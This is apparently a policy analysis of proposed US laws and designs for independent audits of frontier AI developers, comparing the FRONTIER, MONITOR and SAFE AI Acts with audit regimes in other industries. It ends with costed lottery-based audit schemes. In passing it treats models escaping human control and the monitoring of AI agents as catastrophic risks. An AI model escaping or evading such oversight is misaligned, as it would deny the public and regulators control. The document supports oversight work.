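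Both of the FRONTIER Act's checks are audits that developers must buy. The compliance audit has some sensible protections. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor must have experience working with specialists in the safety of advanced models. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report, so it could not legally keep a critical audit private, as some New York employers did.

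But the auditor only checks whether the company kept its own promises. The Commerce Department would set minimum requirements for frameworks, and beyond those a developer with vague commitments would pass more easily than one with precise commitments.

The access clause could also make the auditor's work hard to check later. The developer may restrict note-taking and stop the auditor from copying or removing documents. Some restrictions are necessary because advanced models are a target for thieves. But if most of the evidence stays at the developer's offices, anyone who inspects the auditor's work, as the PCAOB does for accountants, needs access to those offices too. The bill handles this better for IVOs, since both the IVO and the developer must keep the report and its supporting material for at least five years.

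An IVO would report at least every six months. Its report would go to the Commerce Department and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not negotiate changes to a finished report before the government saw it. The IVO would also have to describe any important limits on its access. If these rules had covered METR's November review, Anthropic could still have removed trade secrets from the public copy, but the department would have received the full report. State attorneys general could ask the department to review redactions they thought too broad.

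The IVO must also send a new report within seven days if it decides an earlier favourable finding is no longer valid. Brundage and colleagues had recommended that findings lapse automatically when the conditions behind them change. The bill instead relies on the IVO to notice the change, but it covers any new information, including abilities that emerge after release.

### What an IVO would have to judge

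An IVO would assess whether a developer had reached "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The July bill defines this as enough mitigation for a model's anticipated benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the probability and size of each. A natural way to write the test is

expected benefits > probability of catastrophe × harm from catastrophe

A model with expected benefits of $200 billion and a 1% chance of causing a $10 trillion catastrophe would pass a cost-benefit test, because its expected harm is $100 billion. At a 3% chance, the expected harm would be $300 billion and the model would fail. Aviation rules instead cap the chance of a catastrophic failure, however useful the aircraft is.

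The test has a reasonable purpose, because blocking a model that speeds up medical research could prevent it from saving lives. But it would require a safety auditor to estimate a model's economic and social benefits, probably using forecasts from the company that wants to sell it. Small changes in the estimated chance of a catastrophe could also reverse the result, and Cotra has pointed out that there is no settled way to measure that chance. Two honest IVOs could easily disagree, and a developer could choose the one whose methods suited it.

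The FRONTIER Act also defines catastrophic risk narrowly. The risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The model must also have helped someone make a weapon, carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped human control. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* noted that the June draft, unlike the state laws, had no single-incident requirement. The July text added one. A model that gave hundreds of hospital patients dangerous advice, one patient at a time, would fall outside the definition. The act therefore could not replace audits of medical AI or driverless cars, even when those products use a model that an IVO has assessed.

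### Disciplining an IVO

To get a licence, an IVO would have to show that it was independent of the AI industry and submit a plan describing its methods and its staff's qualifications. It could hire specialist subcontractors but would remain responsible for their work. A large audit firm could therefore hold the licence and hire a small research group to run the technical tests.

The Commerce Department would have to revoke an IVO's licence if the IVO lost its independence, failed to follow its plan in an important way, or relied on obsolete methods. It would also have to revoke the licence if a model the IVO had verified turned out not to meet the standard, unless the IVO showed that it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out.

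This rule gives an IVO a good reason to report faults, because it can no longer lose its licence over a fault it has recorded. The licence is a large part of L in the earlier inequality. The rule might also encourage IVOs to list every conceivable weakness, so that they have a record to point to after any accident. The department would need to check whether the important problems stood out in the reports.

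Revocation would be hard if there were only two or three IVOs, just as CMS can't easily drop the Joint Commission. The bill would have Congress's audit agency report every year on how many IVOs there are, how independent they are and whether they can meet demand, but reporting a shortage wouldn't fix it.

The department could also back-check an IVO's findings by ordering an extra assessment at any time to "reproduce or validate" them. The wording lets the department direct a licensed IVO to do this work, so it could choose a competitor of the IVO being checked. But the July text doesn't require a minimum number of checks, and an IVO that expected one in ten years would have little to fear. The text also doesn't say who would pay for the checks or limit how often a developer may change its IVO, although the department's regulations could add such a limit.

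Injured people could do little to hold an IVO to account. The bill would protect licensed IVOs from lawsuits over catastrophes caused by models they have assessed, except where wilful misconduct led to death or serious injury. Even then, the injured person would need clear and convincing evidence, and an IVO that had met its obligations under the Act and its regulations would be safe from the claim.

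One argument for this protection is that a firm with 35 employees can't pay for a disaster that kills thousands, and might refuse the work if a single mistake could bankrupt it. But the bill also protects careless IVOs and large audit firms that could afford insurance. A cap on damages, or a duty to carry a fixed amount of insurance, would have preserved some of the incentive to audit carefully. Unlike SB 813, the July bill shields the auditor and leaves the developer open to lawsuits.

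The protection seems to conflict with one argument for the bill. In endorsements that Capitol Releases reproduced, Andrew Freedman, head of the non-profit Fathom, called for competing verifiers "who are accountable for real-world outcomes". Under the July text, verifiers would be accountable almost entirely to the department that licenses them.

That department might be weak. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, predicts an underpowered office with fewer resources than the June draft would have provided. The funding clauses support this worry. Developers' fees would cover the cost of a register of companies but not the licensing and supervision of IVOs, which would depend on Congress's yearly budget. The PCAOB has a levy that funds its whole budget, and it still faced deep cuts.

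The same post objects that the July bill would let the department raise the thresholds for coverage but never lower them. As training becomes more efficient, a company may be able to build an equally dangerous model with less computing power and money. Such a company could stay below the thresholds, and only Congress could bring it within the law.

### From a bad report to a government order

If an IVO finds weaknesses, the developer has 14 days to describe what it has done or will do about them. The IVO then has a week to say whether that is adequate, and its opinion goes to the Commerce Department. The July bill does not expressly require the developer to make the changes, although the department's regulations could require corrective action in some circumstances. A company that refused to hire an IVO, denied it access or failed to respond could be fined up to $1 million a day.

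The government's strongest power would apply only to an imminent catastrophic risk. An IVO that found one would have to tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend or restrict the model's development, its release or its use inside the company. A provisional order would last at most 45 days, and the developer could demand a hearing. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day, and anyone who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

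These powers are serious, but they leave a gap between a poor report and an emergency. An IVO might conclude that a developer's monitoring was inadequate and would become dangerous with the next model, but the Secretary could not use the emergency power to halt the model unless the risk was imminent. For the same reason, moderately polluting plants in Gujarat had little to fear from honest audits. The department could narrow the gap by writing firm rules on corrective action.

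In October 2026, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Under it, evaluators would have needed no licence, and the government could have blocked a model only by showing a court that there was an imminent catastrophic risk. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary acts first and the developer can then challenge the final order in court. Requiring the government to go to court first protects a company from a mistaken or politically motivated order, but it could take too long in an emergency. Safety advocates called Anthropic's draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress. The Next Web reported that Anthropic would rewrite the part that overrode state laws because its wording was "not precise enough".

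OpenAI has supported the FRONTIER Act, a shift from the preference for voluntary commitments that it had expressed to NTIA.

### The dispute over state laws and the revised bill

The July bill would have stopped states from placing new obligations on AI developers for catastrophic risk disclosure, outside auditing, and incident reporting. The Foundation for American Innovation, which supports the bill, reads this as giving federal law precedence over new state laws while generally leaving states free to regulate how people use AI. The word "new" leaves some doubt about whether the bill would have overridden existing state laws. The June draft went further, and DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) warned that the June draft could displace three existing state laws on frontier developers.

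One set of federal rules would spare companies from hiring different auditors to answer similar questions in several states. But if the federal system turned out to be weak, it would also prevent states from demanding something stricter, such as auditors assigned by the state. Nobody has yet tried IVOs on advanced AI, which is a good reason to let states test alternatives.

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* criticised the override and the lack of a way for whistleblowers to report violations. The July text let members of the public confidentially report critical safety incidents, so an employee could report that a model had escaped control, but this route doesn't cover an employee who sees a manager hide documents from an IVO. The silence of Boeing's representatives and the dismissals at OpenAI show why this omission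 is significant, and protecting such employees would impose little burden.

Trahan released a summary of a revised bill on 19 November, with the full text to follow, according to Targeted News Service. The revised version no longer overrides stronger state laws. It keeps IVOs and the government's power to block dangerous models but sets no binding federal safety standards, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). The revision has so far left the bill without the formal support of Obernolte, who led the July bill, though Trahan says they are still talking.

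### Approval before release, or government evaluators inside the company

Two other proposals appeared within weeks of the revised FRONTIER Act, and none of the three is law. Each of the other two would create a regulator in the Commerce Department without overriding stronger state laws.

| Proposal | Sponsors | Who does the checking | What the government could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revised FRONTIER Act | Trahan, a Democrat | IVOs | Block dangerous models |
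| MONITOR Act | Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat | IVOs | Refuse the approval that a model needs before release |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Two Democrats and one Republican | Government evaluators inside AI companies | Set safety standards, block a release and limit how fast capabilities grow |

Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, Targeted News Service reported. The bill would require developers to get the government's approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect turn the Trump administration's current practice into law.

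Required approval lets the government act on a poor report without having to prove that a disaster is imminent. A developer with inadequate safeguards can't release the model. But approval also puts more pressure on the IVO, because a developer has much more reason to look for a lenient one if the report can delay a launch worth billions of dollars. For the MONITOR Act to work, officials would have to be willing to overrule an IVO, as the FDA sometimes overrules its private reviewers.

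The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues, in discussing an earlier blueprint for federal oversight, that requiring assessment before release works only if the agency has enough staff and tools to keep up with every release. Otherwise, officials must either delay models because of their own backlog or approve them without proper review. Europe's notified bodies have shown how damaging such backlogs can be. The institute also questioned whether government should build a market of private assessors from scratch. It wrote that with only about five frontier developers to assess, government could do the work faster and more independently.

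Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican from Utah, published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November and a discussion draft soon afterwards. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies released them or used them internally. The models would have to meet government safety standards, and developers would be liable for unintended actions that their models took against third parties.

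Rep. Sara Jacobs said that "no industry gets to police itself" in her office's statement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Maloy said in the statement that the bill "brings in an outside set of eyes". Beyer said the three were still asking experts for comments, so details may change.

The developer could neither choose these evaluators nor take its business elsewhere, so B in the earlier inequality would be close to zero. The evaluators would also see a model before the company began using it for its own research, while a check at release would miss that internal use. The main difficulty would be staffing. The FAA had too few engineers to supervise Boeing closely, and AI developers can pay far more than a public agency. Evaluators who spend years inside one company may also grow friendly with its staff or hope to work there. The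 agency could limit this by moving them between companies and restricting the jobs they may take afterwards.

The draft would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government institute that already tests models by agreement, require developers to limit the growth of their models' capabilities and maintain a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect allow the institute to ban fully automated AI research. Evaluators could then have to check the pace of a company's research as well as the safety of a finished model. Measuring that pace would be hard, since METR's estimates of the speed-up at Anthropic varied widely even though METR had extensive access. A legal limit would need a more precise measure, or a simpler one such as the computing power a company uses.

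Hashim and colleagues call the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three proposals but criticise its timetable. The Commerce Secretary would gain emergency powers almost immediately, but most other measures would begin only after 18 months. The July version of the FRONTIER Act was no quicker. If the Commerce Department took the full 180 days allowed for writing its rules and licensed an IVO that same day, a very large developer would have another year to hire one. If no IVO qualified, the duty to hire one would never begin.

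## Design choices that decide whether a required audit can be trusted

The three proposals in Congress would all require outside checks, but they leave many details to later rules. Other industries have tried most of the options. The table lists one arrangement from each of the nine cases.

| Case | Who picks and pays the checker | Standard | Access | Check on the checker | What the public sees | What can follow a bad report |
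|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat's experiment | Picked by lot, paid from a common pool | Numerical limits | Visits to the plant | Unannounced back-checks | No reports | Closure, mainly for extreme pollution |
| US company accounts | The company | Detailed accounting rules | Records and staff | Regular PCAOB inspections | The auditor's opinion and inspection results | Fines or a ban for a careless auditor |
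| Boeing 737 MAX | Boeing, from its own staff | Limits on failure rates, based on Boeing's assumptions | Full, but staff passed on little | A thinly staffed FAA office | Mainly the inquiries after the crashes | Refusal or grounding |
| European medical devices | The manufacturer | Legal requirements, with room for judgement | Files and factory visits | National authorities, now joined by EU experts | Little of the clinical evidence | No certificate |
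| US hospitals | The hospital | Medicare's conditions | The whole hospital | Repeat inspections of a small sample, until 2020 | Yearly totals | Loss of Medicare payments |
| US driverless cars | No outside checker under federal law | None for the driving itself | What the company submits | None | Crash reports | A recall, or a suspended permit in California |
| New York hiring tools | The employer | A formula with no pass mark | Whatever data the employer or vendor supplies | A city office that waits for complaints | A summary, if the employer posts it | Nothing under this law for a biased tool |
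| METR's reviews of Anthropic | Both sides agree, and donors pay | The developer's own claims | As much as the developer allows | None | Conclusions, sometimes without the main evidence | Embarrassment |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | The developer, from licensed verifiers | Benefits must outweigh catastrophic risk | Records, staff and systems | The Commerce Department can revoke a licence | A redacted report | Fines for not cooperating, and orders in an emergency |

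### Choosing and paying the auditor

The evidence is strongest on who chooses the auditor. A package of reforms in Gujarat, which took that choice away from factories, removed about 80% of the false passes. Labour auditors recorded only 8% fewer violations when the supplier paid for the audit.

*Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022), a review of audit systems in many industries, adds an example from car inspections. Car owners who can choose their inspector tend to choose a lenient one, and they are less likely to return to a testing station that failed their car. Drivers' only power over a station is to go elsewhere, but that seems to be enough to encourage leniency.

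Letting the audited company pay does less harm if the company can't withhold the money, as with the FDA's fees. A levy on all developers would work the same way.

Selling other services to a client can also make an auditor more lenient. Emissions-testing stations with more to sell to drivers passed more cars that exceeded the legal limits, and most of the studies that Raji and colleagues cite on accountants and pay consultants support the same conclusion. One study of experts who advised takeover targets found no such effect. Banning auditors from selling other services to the clients they audit has few drawbacks, so this mostly consistent evidence is enough to justify a ban.

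The evidence on rotation is weaker. When American audit firms changed the partner in charge, researchers found few benefits, although companies corrected their accounts more often in the next two years. Replacing an AI auditor every year would lose what the auditor had learned, for an uncertain gain.

### Access and standards

An auditor can have wide access and still see only what the client has prepared. Patients at 205 English hospitals reported cleaner wards during inspection periods. A study of PwC's labour audits found that the auditors missed major violations, partly because managers had screened records and interviews beforehand. An AI developer could do the same by choosing which employees the auditor meets or supplying a specially prepared copy of a model. The auditor should choose the interviewees and test the version that customers or staff use.

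People outside the official audit can also find faults, but companies sometimes threaten them. Facebook sent a legal demand to New York University researchers who were studying its advertising, and Instagram threatened a German group, AlgorithmWatch. Raji and colleagues list legal immunity as one protection an audit system can offer. Extending that immunity to honest outside researchers would cost a regulator almost nothing and give the regulator a source of information that neither the developer nor the auditor controls.

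Standards are harder to get right. New York's formula is exact but covers little. Europe's platform rules cover much more, but auditors ended up checking paperwork. The facial recognition company Clearview AI claimed perfect accuracy under a civil liberties group's test method, but the test didn't address the main complaint against the company, which was about how it had obtained people's photographs.

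A good standard can also go out of date. Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2025), in *The necessity of AI audit standards boards*, point out that ChatGPT got a new underlying model and the ability to handle images in less than a year. Fixed tests can also leak. OpenAI had access to many of the questions and answers in FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, before outsiders knew it had them. Manheim and colleagues want a permanent board that keeps revising the standards, as the American accounting standards board does when companies invent new kinds of transaction. The proposed board would rely mainly on principles, with some minimum rules.

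Manheim and colleagues also argue that a developer must be able to fail an audit. If an auditor finds a dangerous fault and the developer fixes it before the report comes out, the report should still record it. Otherwise a developer can submit careless work and use the auditor as a free tester. The FDA's private reviewers work much like this, and they rarely recommend refusal. Manheim and colleagues would also be suspicious of a developer whose own records showed no safety failures.

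### Checking the auditor, publishing the report and acting on it

Every scheme in Raji and colleagues' survey that let the audited party choose and pay its auditor also had some form of accreditation. Accreditation is evidently not enough on its own, since TÜV Rheinland was properly designated when it certified the PIP breast implants. Someone also has to check the auditor's work afterwards. Back-checks suit measurements that a second team can repeat, and inspections like the PCAOB's suit the auditor's judgements.

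Raji and colleagues recommend an oversight board that would set standards for AI auditors, discipline them, and decide on rotation and conflicts of interest. The PCAOB's record supports this, although the auditors it supervises still miss a lot.

Publishing audit results mainly helps people who can analyse them, such as the researchers who counted untested AI devices in the FDA's records. Manheim and colleagues also want the auditor's confidentiality agreement to be public so that readers know what the auditor may not tell them, and publishing the agreement would reveal no trade secrets.

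A regulator needs penalties between a reprimand and a shutdown, so that moderate faults have consequences too. For an AI developer, the steps might be a deadline to fix a fault, a limit on who may use the model, a ban on using it for the company's own research, and finally suspension.

### Licensed verifiers that compete

*Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023) supplied much of the theory behind the FRONTIER Act's verifiers. Gillian Hadfield studies law and economics, and Jack Clark co-founded Anthropic. In their scheme, the government sets target outcomes and licenses private regulators to achieve them. Every company in the field must hire one of these regulators. The regulators compete on price and method, but each must meet the government's targets to keep its licence, so in principle they can't compete by being lenient.

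For driverless cars, the target could be an accident rate. A private regulator might meet it by analysing data from its clients' cars and requiring changes to their software.

The best argument for the scheme is that it would encourage people to invent better ways to check AI. Companies spend billions making AI more capable, but few people earn money by inventing better checks. If companies had to buy these checks, the market would attract engineers and investors. Several countries could also license the same private regulator while keeping their own targets, so a developer could satisfy them all without hiring a different regulator in each country.

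Hadfield and Clark acknowledge that competition may fail if there are only two or three developers, that private regulators may help clients cheat, and that governments may neglect their own role, as they did with credit ratings and the 737 MAX.

The targets also work less well where harm is too rare to count. Nobody can measure a yearly rate of pandemics caused with the help of AI. For biological weapons, Hadfield and Clark therefore replace the numerical target with a group of experts who would decide whether a tester's methods justify "high confidence" that a model is safe. That is sensible, but the group would need much of the expertise that the market was supposed to supply.

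Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposes voluntary certification for AI developers. A certified developer could not be sued over its customers' misuse of a model unless it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. Ball compares AI to the telephone, because people cannot sue the phone company when a fraudster makes a call. He adds that only about half of the money awarded in American injury lawsuits reaches the victims. Ball was a fellow at Fathom, the non-profit that later turned his idea into model legislation.

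His safeguard against lenient certifiers is that all of a certifier's clients lose their protection from lawsuits if the government revokes its licence for negligence. A careful developer would then avoid a lax certifier, because another client's disaster could expose the developer to lawsuits too.

Ball himself calls revocation a blunt tool, however, and officials might hesitate to use it. Suppose one certifier had three of the six largest developers as clients and had been careless with one of them. Revoking its licence would also punish the other two.

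The scheme also leaves out any developer that doesn't value the legal protection. The Washington Examiner opinion article *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* accepts voluntary verification for everyday risks but reasonably argues that catastrophic risks are too serious for verification to be optional.

### Making an insurer pay for mistakes

*Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, an AI Frontiers essay republished by the Institute for Law & AI, objects that developers would usually choose and pay the verifiers in these schemes. It proposes compulsory liability insurance instead. An insurer loses its own money if it underestimates a danger, so it has a reason to assess risks carefully.

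Insurance can also make a company careless because someone else will pay for the damage, a problem economists call moral hazard. Trout (2025) asks in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* when insurers prevent more harm than they encourage. Insurers have enforced safety codes, audited their clients and paid for research, but they have also cut prices to win customers and taught clients to comply only on paper or hide information.

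Trout concludes that a broad insurance requirement would work badly if developers could freely choose their insurer. He prefers a narrow requirement that covers only catastrophes and encourages a single specialised insurer for the few largest developers, ideally a mutual (an insurer that its policyholders own). No developer could use an insurer that it alone owned.

In a mutual insurer, each developer would help pay for a rival's disaster, so it would want the rival properly checked. But the developers would all want low premiums too, so the mutual might still be too lenient about dangers they all share. Trout works for a company that insures AI, though he writes that it did not fund the research.

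Insurers aren't ready for this job. According to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, they can't see which models their clients run or whether the safeguards that clients describe exist. Cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature, and insurers never developed a way to verify such claims. Transformer's *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure* adds that an insurer can't reward safer behaviour if it can't model the risk. Insurers would therefore need auditors too, with the advantage that insurers, rather than developers, would hire them.

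The largest losses pose a more basic problem. Suppose a model has a 0.1% chance each year of causing $1 trillion in damage, and the developer's insurance policy pays out at most $10 billion.

expected damage = 0.001 × $1 trillion = $1 billion a year

insurer's expected payout = 0.001 × $10 billion = $10 million a year

The insurer has reason to spend up to $10 million a year on preventing the disaster, one hundredth of what prevention would be worth to everyone else.

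Two proposals are meant to close this gap. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* suggests catastrophe bonds, possibly as a condition of a developer's licence. Investors would put up money in advance, receive regular payments from the developer, and risk losing their money if a defined disaster happened. Trout (2024) proposes a compulsory government programme that would charge developers according to their risk and cover the damage.

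Either would raise the limit, but neither could cover everything. Trout acknowledges that even governments can't pay for an existential disaster. Insurance suits accidents that cost billions, but for anything much worse, someone has to be able to stop the developer beforehand.

### Testing by the government itself

*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compared nine auditing systems, mostly American, in fields such as aviation, accounting and nuclear cybersecurity, to find a rule for dividing audit work between public and private bodies. Public bodies did more of the checking where the possible harm was severe and uncertain, the information was sensitive, and companies' claims were expensive to verify. They also did more where a few companies dominated the industry.

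This led to a rule with three steps:

1. Decide how critical the audit is. If it is highly critical, a public body or an auditor it appoints should do the work.
2. If it is less critical, ask who has the staff, skills and access to do it efficiently, or could acquire them.
3. Match the task to a suitable auditor.

Under this rule, government staff or appointed specialists would run the tests that need access to a model's inner workings or could reveal how to misuse it. Private firms, with public oversight, could audit a developer's management, most of its security, and its scores on standard tests.

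Stein and colleagues estimate that a large jurisdiction would need hundreds of public employees, though they call their estimates rough. They counted about 1,800 staff on the relevant work in American aviation and 1,200 in medical devices. They then adjusted for the size of the AI industry at the time, which they put at $25 billion in revenue, and got 600 to 900 staff from the aviation count and 100 to 200 from the medical device count. Revenue is a poor guide to the number of auditors needed, because a developer can double its sales without doubling the number of models that need testing.

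Stein and colleagues also did not test whether any of the nine systems worked. They assumed that a system is effective if its auditors suit the industry's conditions, and then derived the rule from existing arrangements. Aviation shows why this is risky. They describe public bodies as heavily involved at every stage of certifying aircraft, although the manufacturers' own staff do most of that work.

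The reasoning about secrecy is persuasive even without that evidence. A full test of whether a model can help someone make a pathogen produces a list of what works, so fewer people should see that list than should see an audit of a company's management.

### The case against requiring audits now

BSA, the software companies' trade association, makes their fullest case against requiring audits now in *Enhancing AI Accountability*. BSA accepts that outside audits work in finance, where there are agreed rules and a body to discipline auditors. It argues that AI has neither, and that governments should not require audits until international standards exist. Until then, BSA wants companies to assess their own systems and give the results to regulators that ask for them in an investigation.

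BSA is right about the standards, and the European platform audits show what can happen when a law requires audits before standards exist. But much of an audit doesn't depend on a settled definition of safety. An auditor can already establish whether a developer ran the tests it described, whether its filters were switched on, whether it monitors its own AI agents, and whether managers heard about the failures that staff had found. For example, it took no new science to find that Anthropic's biological filters had not run on its contractors' chats. A law could start by requiring auditors to check facts like these and add judgements about risk later. Early audits would also help improve the standards and give auditors experience they would otherwise gain slowly.

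The shortage of auditors is a good reason to start by requiring audits of only a few developers. BSA also worries about small companies that can't afford audits, and a threshold based on spending or computing power would exempt most of them. A requirement that covered every business using AI would probably create a backlog like Europe's in medical devices.

Leaks are a danger because an auditor that holds copies of several developers' secrets is an attractive target. Auditors can leave sensitive files on the developer's premises, as under the FRONTIER Act, if the regulator also has access there. The developer also doesn't have to hand over customers' personal data if the auditor can run its checks where the data are stored.

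Delay is more serious, because people could die waiting for a useful medical model whose audit is late. If auditors have continuous access, they can do much of the work before a model is finished. The regulator could also allow a restricted release when an audit runs late through no fault of the developer.

Manheim and colleagues favour audits, but they also warn that a weak audit can be worse than none if it lets a company advertise safety that nobody has established. This is a strong argument against a requirement that any paid report would satisfy. It applies even more to voluntary audits, since the company decides whether to have one and often what to publish.

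BSA's alternative depends on a regulator already suspecting something, and on the company's account being complete, which Boeing's account of MCAS was not.

### When the government is the weak point

If developers don't choose their auditors, officials do, and officials face pressures of their own. An industry can capture its regulator without bribing anyone, because officials rely on companies for information and may hope to work for them. FAA managers overruled their own engineers in Boeing's favour.

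One administration might tell a regulator to spare a national champion, while another might use a harsh audit to punish a company whose executives had criticised it. Assigning auditors by lottery makes both harder, because officials can't pick an auditor to suit the result they want. Developers also need a quick way to appeal to a court. Ball would limit interference by confining the licensing body to judging verifiers' competence and giving it no broad power to write rules, but this would also make the body slow to respond to a new danger.

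Hadfield and Clark worry that after a disaster, legislators may start dictating the details of every test. Private auditors would then lose the freedom to devise better tests.

Governments can lose their expertise quickly if they cut posts or pay, as they did at Gujarat's pollution board and the PCAOB. Public testers can also overlook something important even when fully staffed. NIST tested facial recognition software for years without measuring differences between demographic groups. Raji and colleagues report that it did so only after outside researchers had published their own audit. A public monopoly on testing would have prevented that audit. When NIST did measure the differences, it found that Asian and African American people were up to 100 times more likely than white men to be misidentified.

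### A levy and a lottery for six developers

A scheme for the six companies in the White House accord could combine the better-supported choices. By law, each would pay a levy in proportion to its spending on AI, fixed for five years at a time so that neither the companies nor a hostile government could easily cut it. A regulator would approve teams of auditors in four areas:

- biological and chemical misuse
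- cyberattacks and theft of models
- misalignment and loss of human control
- the company's management, records and response to incidents

For each company and area, the regulator would choose an audit team at random from those with no disqualifying ties. The team would serve for three years and replace some of its members during that time. A developer could object only because of a conflict of interest or a security risk.

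The audit team would have continuous access and write a full report each year, with an update whenever a new model or a change in safeguards made an earlier conclusion unreliable. The regulator and the developer would receive the report at the same time. The developer could correct factual errors, but the regulator would keep the original. The regulator would then have 60 days to publish a summary and say what it would do about each serious finding.

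A second team would repeat part of the work in a quarter of the audits, chosen at random and without warning. It would rerun tests on a preserved copy of the model and check records against the report. The regulator's own staff would review the first team's choice of tests. The chance of discovering a false report through these repeat audits is at most 25%. That would be too low if auditors depended on pleasing developers, but the lottery removes most of their reason to please them.

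The cost depends mainly on team size. METR's longest review used about two and a half people for eleven weeks, while Stein and colleagues assume up to a dozen auditors for a single threat. The figures below assume 24 audits of eleven weeks each and a 44-week working year. The prices are also assumptions rather than quotes. An auditor costs $600,000 a year including overheads, because the scheme has to compete with AI developers for staff. A repeat costs half as much as the original audit. The regulator employs 40 people at $300,000 each, and computing and secure rooms cost $15 million.

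| | 2.5 auditors per team | 6 auditors per team | 12 auditors per team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working time for 24 audits | 15 person-years | 36 person-years | 72 person-years |
| Audits | $9.0m | $21.6m | $43.2m |
| Six partial repeats | $1.1m | $2.7m | $5.4m |
| Regulator's staff | $12.0m | $12.0m | $12.0m |
| Computing and secure rooms | $15.0m | $15.0m | $15.0m |
| Total per year | $37.1m | $51.3m | $75.6m |
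| Average per developer | $6.2m | $8.6m | $12.6m |

The middle estimate is about a quarter of one per cent of $3.3 billion, the annual AI spending at which the FRONTIER Act's stricter check starts to apply to a company. If the regulator needed 300 staff instead of 40, the total would rise to about $129 million, or $21.5 million per developer, which the companies could still easily afford.

Finding enough specialists would be much harder. A lottery among four teams in each of four areas would require 16 teams. With six specialists per team, that is 96 people, more than twice METR's entire staff.

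The audits and repeats would also require only about 40 person-years of work a year from those 96 people. If they earned the rest of their income by consulting for AI developers, the scheme would create the ties it was meant to avoid. The fund could instead pay them all full-time and have them develop new tests between audits, which would add about $33 million and bring the total to roughly $85 million.

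Existing ties would shrink the pool further. Many people who understand advanced models have worked for a developer, own its shares, or live with someone who does. Suppose there are k teams in an area and each has a chance t of a disqualifying tie to any given developer. The scheme needs two free teams, one for the audit and one for a possible repeat. If the ties are independent, the chance of having fewer than two is

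tᵏ + k(1 − t)tᵏ⁻¹

With four teams in each area and a one-in-three chance that a team has a tie to the developer, about 11% of audits, or three of the 24, would have fewer than two teams without ties. If the chance of a tie were one in two, the figure would be 31%, or seven or eight audits. With that same chance and only two teams in each area, it would be 75%. Ties are probably not independent, because researchers in this field often share employers and friends, so the shortages would cluster around the developers that have hired the most people.

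The regulator could respond by relaxing the rules on auditors' ties to developers in a fixed order. A team leader should never have a financial stake in the developer. A former employee could still do a narrow technical task under that leader if the connection were made public. Where fewer than two teams were free, a government institute could do the audit or the repeat. It would be the natural first choice for biological tests anyway. In the early years, the regulator might have to audit two areas properly and postpone the other two. It should say so openly, so that nobody takes a report on a company's management as evidence that its models are safe.
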